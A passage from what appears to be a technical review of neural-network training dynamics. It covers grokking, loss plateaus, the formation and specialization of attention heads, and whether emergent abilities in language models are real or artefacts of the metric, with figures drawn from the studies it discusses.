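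The cubic teacher also has only one direction, so the neurons divide into aligned and unaligned ones instead of dividing several teacher units among themselves. Alignment raises the normalized overlap between two neurons from nearly 0 to about 0.67 in absolute value, if each aligned neuron has Φ = ±1 and a squared length of 0.5 in other, random directions. In the two-unit committee machine, specialization instead lowers this overlap from 1 to 0.

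Modular addition looks more like a division of labor. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 512 ReLU neurons on the full addition table for p = 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together they covered all 11. But the paper's analysis of squared activations shows that neurons with small initial weights evolve almost independently. Frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner tends to have a large initial amplitude and well-matched phases in the input and output weights. Neurons can therefore end up with different frequencies because their initial weights differ, rather than because they respond to one another's errors as in the committee machine.

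### Learned features and weight decay

Another explanation is that a network first memorizes with nearly fixed features and learns useful ones later. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) attributes this account to Kumar and colleagues and presents a solvable model with a similar separation between the two stages. One input equals the label times a small number ε, and d other inputs are random noise. The student's output is uv times the informative input plus a linear function of the noise inputs.

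The noise weights adjust first and fit much of the training set by chance correlations. The informative contribution, θ = εuv, then follows approximately

dθ/dt = 2εqθ(1 − θ) − 2λθ,

where λ is the weight decay and q is about 1 − d/n when λ is small. With 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and ε = 0.01, the time constant without weight decay is about 500. The delay comes from a product of two weights, as in the one-unit linear network, and there are no interchangeable units.

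The effect of initial weight scale also supports this account. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) kept the data, architecture and regularization fixed and multiplied the initial weights by a constant. Grokking, defined there as a delay longer than the time needed to fit the training set, began at a factor of about 0.4 for modular addition. An equilibrium state does not depend on the initial weights, so the first-order theory could explain this result only through the time networks spend in a metastable state. Networks can also generalize before they overfit, the reverse of the order in grokking. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) proves that under mean-field initialization, a scaling that lets features change early, overfitting occurs only at times that grow with width.

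In the circuit-efficiency account of Varma and colleagues, as Rubin and colleagues summarize it, the generalizing solution is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. Weight decay should then favor the generalizing solution and shorten the delay before generalization. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found this pattern in small transformers trained on addition modulo 97. The estimated threshold for grokking was a weight decay of 0.0158. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the delay from 1,090 to 83 passes through the data, but training collapsed at a weight decay of 10.

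The threshold comes from runs of fixed length, so some networks below it might have grokked later. Grokking also does not always require weight decay. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, when λ = 0, θ approaches one and the student groks. In the example above, a weight decay of 0.0001 leaves a final θ of about 0.9, while 0.001 drives θ to zero and prevents grokking.

### Sparse subnetworks

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples to compute the parity of three out of 40 inputs. They repeatedly removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights to find the smallest subnetwork that reproduced the full network's predictions. After grokking, this subnetwork had only six or eight neurons in each of the five runs. These neurons had about the same average weight norm as the others until slightly before grokking, when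 their norm began to grow rapidly and that of the others decayed.

This resembles the mixed phase, with a few useful neurons among many that contribute nothing. The neurons in the small subnetwork may also divide the task among themselves. Eight neurons are enough to detect the eight possible settings of three bits separately, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a six-neuron version. They suggest this interpretation because the sizes match, but they did not establish what each neuron computes. Rapid norm growth would also be consistent with a search for the relevant inputs, and single-unit networks also plateau on parity.

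### Grokking in linear models

In a linear model, the sudden jump can come from how accuracy is defined. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024) trained a linear student on labels from a linear teacher, both without hidden units. They counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a threshold.

Let λ now be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, and let ν be an eigenvalue of the training inputs' covariance matrix. At learning rate η, the losses are

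training loss = ⟨ν exp(−4ηνt)⟩ and test loss = ⟨exp(−4ηνt)⟩,

averaged over the eigenvalues. The extra factor ν gives the slowly learned directions less weight in the training loss. Late in training, with λ below 1, the test loss exceeds the training loss by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)², which is about 380 for λ = 0.9. Both losses decrease smoothly, but the training loss crosses the accuracy threshold first. For a small threshold, the delay is approximately

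−ln(1 − √λ) / (2η(1 − √λ)²).

| Inputs per training example | Delay |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4/η |
| 0.5 | 7.2/η |
| 0.9 | 564/η |

The delay can therefore be long even though nothing special happens in the network when accuracy rises. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also found grokking in linear models and Gaussian processes, and lengthened the delay by adding irrelevant input dimensions. These cases show that grokking does not require hidden-unit specialization.

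Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solved two simple models in which grokking is a phase transition rather than a product of the accuracy measure, and derived the distribution of grokking times. They traced the transition to the locality of the teacher's rule, so grokking need not involve specialization even when it is a phase transition.

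### When Fourier features form

The jump in test accuracy could mark the formation of Fourier features if they appear only then, or the point at which they outweigh memorized patterns if they appear earlier. Recent experiments disagree, partly because they measure different things.

He and colleagues also trained their network on 75 percent of the table for p = 23, with strong weight decay. During memorization, all frequencies in a neuron grew, but at different speeds. Later, one frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss dropped. By contrast, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, studied a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. The concentration of its embedding weights in a few frequencies stayed low during memorization and rose sharply during the transition.

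These results can be compatible. If all frequencies grow together, a measure of concentration stays low even though the useful frequency is getting stronger. An experiment therefore needs to track both the amplitude of the frequency that eventually dominates and its share of the total. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes internal variables that align with the correct frequencies before test accuracy jumps. Such early progress alone does not favor specialization as the explanation, since *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives the choice of frequencies from training-data statistics in the leading terms of the gradient.

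Test accuracy on addition needs a correction as well. A network that has memorized 3 + 5 often answers 5 + 3 correctly. In Merrill and colleagues' addition experiment, accuracy before grokking matched the share of test pairs that could be solved by swapping the two numbers. Removing these pairs from the test set would show more clearly when the network learns the general rule.

### Does the transition sharpen with size?

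Bi and colleagues found that the boundary for addition sharpened as p grew, and they found support for a transition in subtraction and multiplication too. Their distributions across random seeds have a single peak, which counts against an ordinary first-order transition but less clearly against Rubin and colleagues' theory. In that theory's mixed phase, aligned and unaligned neurons coexist in the same network. If every large network has nearly the same fraction of aligned neurons, a measure of the whole network has one peak across seeds. The theory's limit also requires the width to grow like P⁴. Going from p = 53 to p = 397 would require about 3,100 times as many neurons, but Bi and colleagues kept the architecture fixed. A closer test would measure the amplitude of each frequency in each neuron and look for two groups within a network.

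A sharper boundary in the amount of data does not imply a longer delay between memorization and generalization. *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) reports that the delay in small transformers shrank roughly as p^(−1.4). Test accuracy at memorization was about 38 percent for p between 23 and 41 but 76 percent for p = 97. At a fixed training fraction, each number appears in more training pairs when p is larger, which may be why generalization comes sooner.

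The timing can also be very regular. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 30 two-layer networks on addition modulo 97, varying both the initial weights and the training examples. All 30 reached 99 percent test accuracy between the 170th and 182nd passes through the training data. If each network as a whole had to escape a metastable state by chance, the standard deviation of the waiting times would typically be about as large as their mean. Steady growth from a small start fits the results better.

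### Observations that separate the accounts

| Account | Characteristic prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| First-order transition | near the threshold, neurons in one network form an aligned and an unaligned group | one continuous range of alignments at all sizes |
| From fixed to learned features | larger initial weights lengthen the delay | the useful features form before the network fits its training set |
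| Circuit efficiency | moderate weight decay shortens the delay | the delay does not depend on weight decay |
| Sparse and dense subnetworks | a few neurons grow and take over the predictions | the same neurons determine the predictions throughout |
| Accuracy threshold | test loss falls smoothly through the jump | test loss stays flat, then drops |
| Committee-machine specialization | similar units separate while test loss is still flat | units separate only after the jump |

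Several explanations can be true of the same network. For example, weight decay could remove a dense subnetwork while learned features replace fixed ones. But the accuracy-threshold explanation does not fit Rubin and colleagues' 700-unit networks, where the test loss stayed flat and later dropped.

Varying width would help test the first-order theory. With the other settings fixed, the critical u implies that a network four times as wide needs twice as many examples. The linear model has no hidden width, so its delay formula does not include this effect.

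Verma's measurements of attention heads test the committee-machine prediction most directly. The average similarity between heads' attention patterns rose from 0.93 to 0.995 near the jump, then fell to 0.88 while accuracy stayed high. Because the heads differentiated only after the jump, their differentiation cannot have caused it. The transition also occurred in architectures without attention. These results do not rule out specialization among neurons in other layers, which the similarity measure does not cover.

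## Plateaus and attention patterns in transformers

A loss plateau, unlike grokking, can occur in a transformer that trains only on fresh examples. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply. In small experiments, the drop often comes when an attention head begins to attend to the right positions in the sequence. One head can make this change alone, whereas specialization requires several units or heads that first behave alike and then take on different roles.

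### Attention, copy heads and induction heads

If hⱼ is the vector that represents the token at position j, then an attention head, when computing its output at position i, gives position j the score

(W_K hⱼ)·(W_Q hᵢ),

where the key weights W_K and the query weights W_Q are trainable. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention uses the scores directly. The head multiplies each position's vector by a matrix of value weights and adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights. The weights for all pairs of positions form the attention pattern.

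A copy head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token into the current token's vector. An induction head in a later layer uses this information to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. The vector for "Lovelace" then includes the information that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", the induction head gives a high attention score to positions that carry this information, so the model predicts "Lovelace".

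*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) marks a "phase change" interval on the loss curves of language models. It measures in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) credits it with introducing the term "induction head" and providing extensive evidence that these heads form abruptly and contribute to in-context learning.

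### A plateau with a single head

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on simple sequence tasks. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers, each from 1 to 16, and outputs the first number followed by the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17. The network has one layer with one linear-attention head, and every training step uses 256 new sequences.

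During the plateau, the network gets the first output right and most of the others wrong. If it guessed the other 15, about 12 percent of its outputs would be correct. It also learns partial solutions to other tasks. When adding multi-digit numbers, it learns the leading digit early, and when permuting a sequence, it outputs the right tokens in the wrong order. In the main task, the plateau comes before most of the useful learning, whereas the committee machine has already removed most of its error when it reaches its plateau.

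The network also starts to repeat itself, and within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs match the next one. The hidden states, the vectors that represent the different output positions, become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither pattern is present at initialization. Repetition in the training data cannot fully explain this. In a task where neighboring target outputs always differ, the network still uses only a few distinct tokens, and the cosine similarity rises to 0.8. When the task is to repeat the first input, the loss has no noticeable plateau.

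Gopalani and Hu measured attention progress as the share of total absolute attention that falls on the relevant positions. It rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely fell. They then intervened on different parts of the network:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the relevant positions by 10 from the start | faster learning, peak similarity about 0.6 |
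| Multiply it by 0.2 or 0.5 | much longer plateau |
| Fix the attention and embedding weights at their final values | no significant plateau |
| Fix the feed-forward layer at its final values | plateau remains |
| Fix the embeddings and output layer at their final values | plateau remains |

These interventions are strong evidence that learning where to attend is the bottleneck. Gopalani and Hu leave open why this learning takes so long. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) offers one possible reason in its analysis of attention trained from small initial weights. Near zero, the dynamics of the query and key weights have no linear term, so these weights stay small while other weights grow and align along one direction. This would be a small-weight plateau, which does not require several heads.

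### Parallel hidden states and identical units

Gopalani and Hu mention the committee machine as a related explanation of plateaus, and the collapsed state they describe resembles a symmetric plateau. In both, vectors that later differ are nearly parallel. These are the weight vectors of different hidden units on the symmetric plateau, but the representations of different tokens in the transformer.

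If all units in a feed-forward layer had the same incoming and outgoing weights, the layer would add a multiple of the same vector at every position, producing parallel token representations. But different units can also produce parallel representations. For example, three units with outputs of 3, 1 and −2 at every position produce the same vector everywhere.

A head that attends almost equally to all earlier positions could make the representations at different positions nearly parallel, because it passes on nearly the same mixture at each one. Gopalani and Hu found that the representations were nearly parallel just after the attention layer but not just before it. This is consistent with the explanation, but they do not establish that such attention is the cause.

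Fixing the feed-forward layer at its final weights tests specialization more directly. If the plateau lasted because the neurons had not yet taken on different roles, this should have removed it. The plateau remained, which is evidence against neuron specialization as its cause. Differentiation between heads cannot be the cause either, because the network has only one head. Symmetry inside the head could still be the cause, since the attention score is a sum of products, one for each row of the key and query matrices, and these rows are interchangeable. The interventions cannot test that possibility because they change the whole attention pattern.

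Representations collapse in a similar way early in the training of language models. Gopalani and Hu gave 100 science questions to four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and compared the last-layer representations of the eight tokens each model generated. Average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 at initialization and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. The collapse is therefore not limited to toy tasks, but these checks did not include interventions on attention. Most of the collapse in OLMo-2 was over by step 600, so it probably does not explain skills that appear much later.

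### How a copy head forms

Lavie and colleagues calculated how much data a network needs to learn the copy head's attention pattern. The network reads a sequence of L tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of size V. At each position it has to output the previous token, except at the first position, where it outputs the last token of the sequence. The teacher is an attention pattern rather than a set of hidden units.

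As in the equilibrium theory of the committee machine, they looked for the most probable state of a network trained on P fixed sequences. They wrote the attention pattern as

c₁ × (uniform attention) + c_G × (attention to the previous token),

with both patterns scaled to the same overall size. The coefficients c₁ and c_G are the order parameters. Uniform attention gives the network only the frequencies of the tokens in the sequence, while attention to the previous token solves the task.

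With softmax, the attention weights at each position add up to one, so c_G determines c₁ and only one number is free. The formula for the most probable state balances a cost and a benefit. The cost grows with the square of the gap between the previous token's score and the other scores. While the network still explains little of the labels, the benefit grows roughly with the square of the previous token's attention weight. For a sequence of 25 tokens, the values are:

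| Score gap | Weight on previous token | Gap squared | Weight squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 24% | 4 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 69% | 16 | 0.48 |

Raising the gap from 0 to 4 carries 16 times the penalty of raising it from 0 to 1, but roughly 55 times the benefit. A strong copying state can therefore become favorable while intermediate states are not. The calculation has two minima, one with nearly uniform attention and one with copying. At about 300 training sequences, the copying minimum becomes the deeper one, and the loss drops in a first-order transition. The critical number of sequences grows roughly as L ln² L.

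Linear attention behaves differently because its weights do not have to sum to one. With very little data, the head contributes nothing and both coefficients are zero. Reversing the sign of the whole attention pattern does not change the network's probability, because the output weights can reverse sign too. As P increases, c₁ grows continuously from zero and breaks this symmetry. The formula places this transition at about 23 sequences, and networks trained on 100 attend to all tokens about equally.

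The copying coefficient c_G becomes important later, around 320 sequences by the theory's estimate. By then the symmetry is broken, so the change from uniform attention to copying is a smooth crossover. The loss has a plateau between the two stages, even though only the first is a phase transition.

Networks trained with Adam and networks sampled with noisy gradient descent closely followed both predictions. With softmax, every Adam run reached the predicted state. With linear attention, some runs ended in worse minima, and Lavie and colleagues report only the runs that reached the best minimum. The theory also assumes a very large model dimension and strong regularization. Like other equilibrium theories, it predicts how much data is required for copying but not how long a plateau lasts during training.

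Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying with softmax attention appears without warning. Gopalani and Hu measured gradual progress in attention, but this does not contradict that conclusion, because they followed single networks over time. The final state can change abruptly at a critical amount of data even if a network approaches that state gradually during training.

The calculation has only one head, so the jump cannot come from heads taking on different roles. The calculation is closer to the grokking model of Rubin and colleagues with a single teacher direction, where aligning with one target is enough to cause a first-order transition.

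### Waiting at log K

A network's training can also stall because the network does not use part of its input. In the task from *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026), each string B has K possible targets, and a short selector string z determines which is correct. Without using z, the best a network can do is assign equal probability to all K targets, which gives a loss of log K (about 3.0 for K = 20). Transformers with four layers and four heads per layer reached this loss within a few hundred steps, stayed there, sometimes for thousands of steps, and then dropped to nearly zero loss.

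The number of targets, K, sets the height of this plateau but not its length. With 10,000 distinct examples, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps for every K from 5 to 36. With 20,000 examples, it lasted about 3,950 steps. Over a wider range, its length grew roughly as the number of examples to the power 1.2.

Most of these measurements used a single random seed, but the wait varies a lot between seeds. Across nine settings with three seeds each, the standard deviation of the wait ranged from 22 to 71 percent of its mean, with a median of 31 percent. For K = 36 at the standard learning rate, the mean was 10,867 steps and the standard deviation was 3,349. The growth of the wait with data size is therefore better established than the exact exponent.

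Variation of this size is not surprising for a saddle escape. If a quantity starts at a random Gaussian value and grows exponentially at a fixed rate, the logarithm of the starting value determines the escape time. The standard deviation of the escape time is then about 21 percent of its mean when the starting value has a typical size of 1/100, as in a committee machine with 10,000 inputs. It is about 36 percent when the typical size is 1/√128, where 128 is the width of this transformer. The same calculation applies whether the growing quantity is a difference between units or the strength of one attention pattern, so the variation does not favor specialization as the explanation.

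Sahasrabudhe also found direct signs of a saddle. During the plateau, the loss curved downward in at least one direction. For K = 20, this curvature was about 560 times weaker than the strongest upward curvature. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 made the plateau 3.6 times longer, whereas in the committee machine, raising a small learning rate speeds up escape. Noise may hold the network near the saddle, as Sato and colleagues found for duplicated units, but noise could have a similar effect at other kinds of saddle.

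Before the transition, removing any single head had little effect on the loss. Midway through it, for K = 20, removing one first-layer head raised the loss by 1.72, while removing any of the other three raised it by slightly more than 1. After the transition, removing any one of the four raised it by more than 3. These results fit a search in which one head begins to pass on the selector and the others later do the same. They do not establish whether the heads were alike before the transition or performed different functions after it.

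Networks without attention had the same kind of plateau, so it does not require differentiation between heads. Two-layer linear networks never left the plateau, because using the selector requires a nonlinear combination of B and z. The need to find this combination most likely causes the plateau both with and without attention. Differentiation among hidden neurons may still contribute, but that would need a separate test.

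### Heads that join one at a time

A network with several attention heads can learn a task in stages. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied in-context linear regression in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*. Each sequence contains pairs of inputs x and labels y = w·x, with a new random w for every sequence, and ends with an input whose label the network has to predict.

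If each head has a single matrix in place of separate key and query weights, one head can solve the whole task. From small initial weights, the loss has one plateau and one abrupt drop, however many heads there are. The length of the plateau grows like the logarithm of the inverse initial weight size. The plateau comes from the small initial weights, and the heads do not need to learn different parts of the task.

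The result changes when each head has separate key and query vectors, because a head can then handle only one input direction. In an example with four input directions of variance 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss fell in four steps. With 31 labeled examples per sequence, the fixed-point formula gives successive losses of about 1, 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.14. At each drop, another head's key vector aligned with a new direction. Zhang and colleagues saw the same difference between single and multiple drops in experiments with softmax attention.

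The heads that have not yet joined are idle. More heads shorten the waits because, as Zhang and colleagues found in their later work on saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the largest starting values then lie closer together. Under the growth law dv/dt = v², a head that starts at v₀ becomes large after a time of about 1/v₀. Suppose that the starting values are Gaussian with standard deviation ε:

| Heads | Largest two starting values, typically | Approximate waiting times |
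|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03ε and 0.30ε | 0.97/ε and 3.4/ε |
| 25 | 1.97ε and 1.52ε | 0.51/ε and 0.66/ε |

With 25 heads, the leading head becomes large about twice as fast, and the next one follows much sooner. (This ignores the fact that the next head usually learns a weaker direction.)

These heads end up with different roles, so they do differentiate. But an idle head only has to grow large enough to add a missing direction, whereas the committee machine's units have to become different from each other.

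Heads sometimes develop together on this kind of task rather than one at a time. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), softmax heads followed similar training trajectories and split into positive and negative heads, whose contributions have opposite signs. This pattern persisted for the rest of training. Networks with several heads did better than those with one, but adding further heads made almost no difference.

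### Heads that start together and separate

The closest attention counterpart of the committee machine is the model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*. Each sequence has one relevant token among tokens of pure noise, and the network must retrieve it. The relevant token contains a signal along a fixed direction a and another along a second direction b, with the sign of the second signal random for each sequence. The network averages the outputs of several softmax heads.

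All heads first turn towards a, which helps on every sequence. A head that also turns towards b does better when the sign is positive but worse when it is negative. Two heads can handle both signs if one turns towards a + b and the other towards a − b. In a simulation with 10,000-dimensional tokens, the heads learned the common direction after about one unit of training time and began to separate after about ten. The delay before they separate grows logarithmically with the token dimension.

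This transition has the main features of specialization. The heads are active and similar on the plateau, and the loss falls when a difference between them becomes large. The heads also have to find the direction b, but no head could get its full benefit alone. The plateau therefore involves both searching for b and differentiating the heads. The same combination appears in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), where all heads first focus on the most important attention pattern and some later move to other patterns.

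*Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes the retrieval model with a fixed training set. As the ratio of training sequences to token dimension increases, the heads separate at a continuous phase transition. If several signals differ in strength, the heads learn them in a series of such transitions, from strongest to weakest. When regularization is weak, there can also be an intermediate phase in which the heads' weights differ only because they fit chance patterns in the training set.

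They also connected the critical amount of data to the waiting time in training. For the first signal, in the limit of very small initial weights and strong regularization,

waiting time / ln(√D/η) = critical data ratio / regularization strength = 1/C,

where D is the token dimension, η is the scale of the initial weights, and C measures how steeply the loss curves downward at zero weights. A strong signal has a large C, so it needs both less data and less training time. This result covers a version of the task without a common direction a, in which the heads start near zero and separate as soon as they learn anything. It therefore does not cover the later escape from a plateau where the heads already share a direction.

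Catteau and colleagues looked for a similar change in BERT-Small, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained separate models on different amounts of text from books and Wikipedia, with five runs per amount, and measured how often the best head attended between a word and its grammatical parent. This score rose sharply over a range of data sizes and varied more between runs near the rise. They regard this as strong support for a phase transition, although they acknowledge experiments at finite size cannot prove one. The score measures only the best head, so it would also rise if one head found a grammatical pattern without separating from a group of similar heads.

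## Skills that appear suddenly in language models

A skill may appear suddenly while a single language model is training, or it may be absent in small models and present in larger ones. The best-known curves of "emergent abilities" plot scores against model size, so each point is a different, fully trained model. Specialization theory covers changes that occur during training or as the amount of data increases, but it does not directly predict a jump between models of different sizes.

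An abrupt change during training can still cause a jump across model sizes. This would happen if every model's performance stayed on a plateau before it learned a skill, larger models left the plateau sooner, and developers trained all the models for the same number of steps. Models that left in time would have the skill and the others would lack it, so a plot of performance against size would show a step even though no size is critical. Training the smaller models for longer, or on more relevant data, would move the step. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Snell and others in which fine-tuning on a task made the skill appear at smaller sizes.

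### Jumps that come from the metric

Suppose a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with the same probability, and the errors are independent. An exact-match score counts the answer only if all ten tokens are right, so the score equals the per-token accuracy to the tenth power.

| Per-token accuracy | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
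| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, exact match rises more than fivefold. A model whose true score is 0.001 would usually score zero on a test with 100 questions.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most reported emergent abilities appear sudden because of how they are scored. They tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. On longer answers, the share that was exactly right jumped as model size increased, but the number of wrong tokens fell steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92 percent of the abilities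 that annotators had marked as emergent were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores.

The argument shows that a score can rise steeply while the model changes gradually, but per-token accuracy could still jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also objects to the numerical criterion that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent at four successive model sizes would fall below their cutoff, although the rise from 20 to 90 percent is plainly a jump.

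### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and a squared-error score all improved markedly only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. This is evidence that the threshold is not purely an artefact of the metric. But the curves plot scores against loss instead of time, so they do not show how quickly the skill developed during training.

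Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they repeated each experiment with many random seeds. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds per size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

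As size increased, the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. If 30 percent of runs succeed at one size and 50 percent at the next, someone who trains one model at each size has a 35 percent chance of seeing a failure followed by a success. That jump is real for those two models, but it does not mark a critical size. Zhao and colleagues did find an apparent minimum size, however, with successful runs first appearing at three layers or two attention heads per layer.

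They then reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, using 80 different seeds, and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the data, most copies scored near zero. At 10 percent, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all copies scored around 25 percent or higher. At the 10 percent mixture, the distribution of the loss on the answers also had more than one peak (a statistical test rejected a single peak, p < 0.001).

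This threshold in the data mixture is the result closest to specialization theory, because two coexisting groups are a sign of a first-order transition. But the failed copies may have just needed more time to escape a saddle. Training them for longer would help test this. The copies near zero had also failed to learn the answer format, so we can infer little from the jump about their knowledge of the subjects. All copies of a model three times as large succeeded at the 10 percent mixture, but they trained for five passes through the data instead of two.

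In another experiment, the two groups of runs had learned different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, most runs followed the grammatical rule every time, while some never did. Two peaks can therefore appear because runs learned different rules, as well as because some runs learned and others didn't.

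### Sudden syntax in BERT

Language models' sudden acquisition of grammar within single training runs is well documented. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-Base, a larger version of BERT-Small, from three random seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of the drop, some attention heads abruptly began to link words with their grammatical parents, according to a measure much like the one Catteau and colleagues later used. Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a test that pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones. Both changes remained abrupt under continuous measures.

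Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Treatment of grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the attention pattern was penalized throughout training, neither the pattern nor the grammatical skill had a clear onset. This is good evidence that the pattern, or something closely tied to it, helps cause the skill. Comparing finished models would not have revealed the connection, because the strength of the pattern did not correlate with performance across random seeds.

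The heads end up with different roles. One may link adjectives to nouns while another links verbs to their objects. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether these heads were alike before the drop, and their penalty acts on grammatical attention, not on differences between heads. A specialization account would need evidence on both points.

Their experiments with temporary penalties suggest another explanation. A brief early penalty made the attention pattern appear sooner than in an ordinary run, while a long one prevented the abrupt change. Chen and colleagues suggest that the brief penalty let the model learn other word associations first, which made grammatical attention easier to learn. Networks learn staircase targets in a similar way.

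### A claimed phase transition in a small model

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. At each checkpoint, they generated text, divided it into windows of 21 words, and counted how many words in each window occurred in the training text. They report an abrupt reorganization between epochs 230 and 250 in all five runs, although the loss curves were smooth.

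Their main diagnostic is the variance of these counts divided by their mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes independent rare events. The ratio started near 1 for correct words and ended well below 1, while for incorrect words it moved the other way. Hong and Hong interpret this reversal as a change from scattered to regular word use.

But a window of 21 words cannot contain more than 21 correct ones, so a Poisson distribution is the wrong baseline. If each word is correct independently with probability p, the number of correct words is binomial, with mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). The variance-to-mean ratio is then 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect words. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A model that gradually makes fewer errors would produce the whole reversal without any reorganization.

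This calculation does not explain the sharp bends or the temporary peak in the number of different incorrect words that Hong and Hong report. The peak could arise because the model was starting to write longer words, which offer more possible misspellings. The model also wrote the most probable character at each position by default, so a small shift in probabilities could change the text abruptly. Hong and Hong compare the peak to crossing a barrier in a first-order transition, but they measured nothing inside the network and did not vary its size. Their results show that the model learned to write words fairly quickly, but do not establish that it went through a phase transition.

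### The quantization hypothesis

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that much of what a language model learns consists of discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta. The model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. The k-th quantum in this order helps with a fraction of the data proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

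If each quantum reduces the loss equally on the examples that need it, the avoidable loss left after a model learns n quanta is proportional to the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k above n, which scales roughly as n^(−α). If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters can learn ten times as many quanta. If learning each quantum instead requires a fixed number of relevant examples, n grows like D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the total number of examples. For α = 0.4, ten times the data gives about 5.2 times as many quanta and roughly halves the avoidable loss.

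Michaud and colleagues confirmed this account on artificial data with 500 parity tasks that appeared with unequal frequency. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, and networks learned the common tasks first. As with Nguyen and Barbier's features, many separate drops added up to a smooth decline in the total loss.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that the tokens with gradual improvement depend on several quanta. This explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any gradual curve. They also had only one run per size, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise. They call universal discreteness probably their riskiest assumption.

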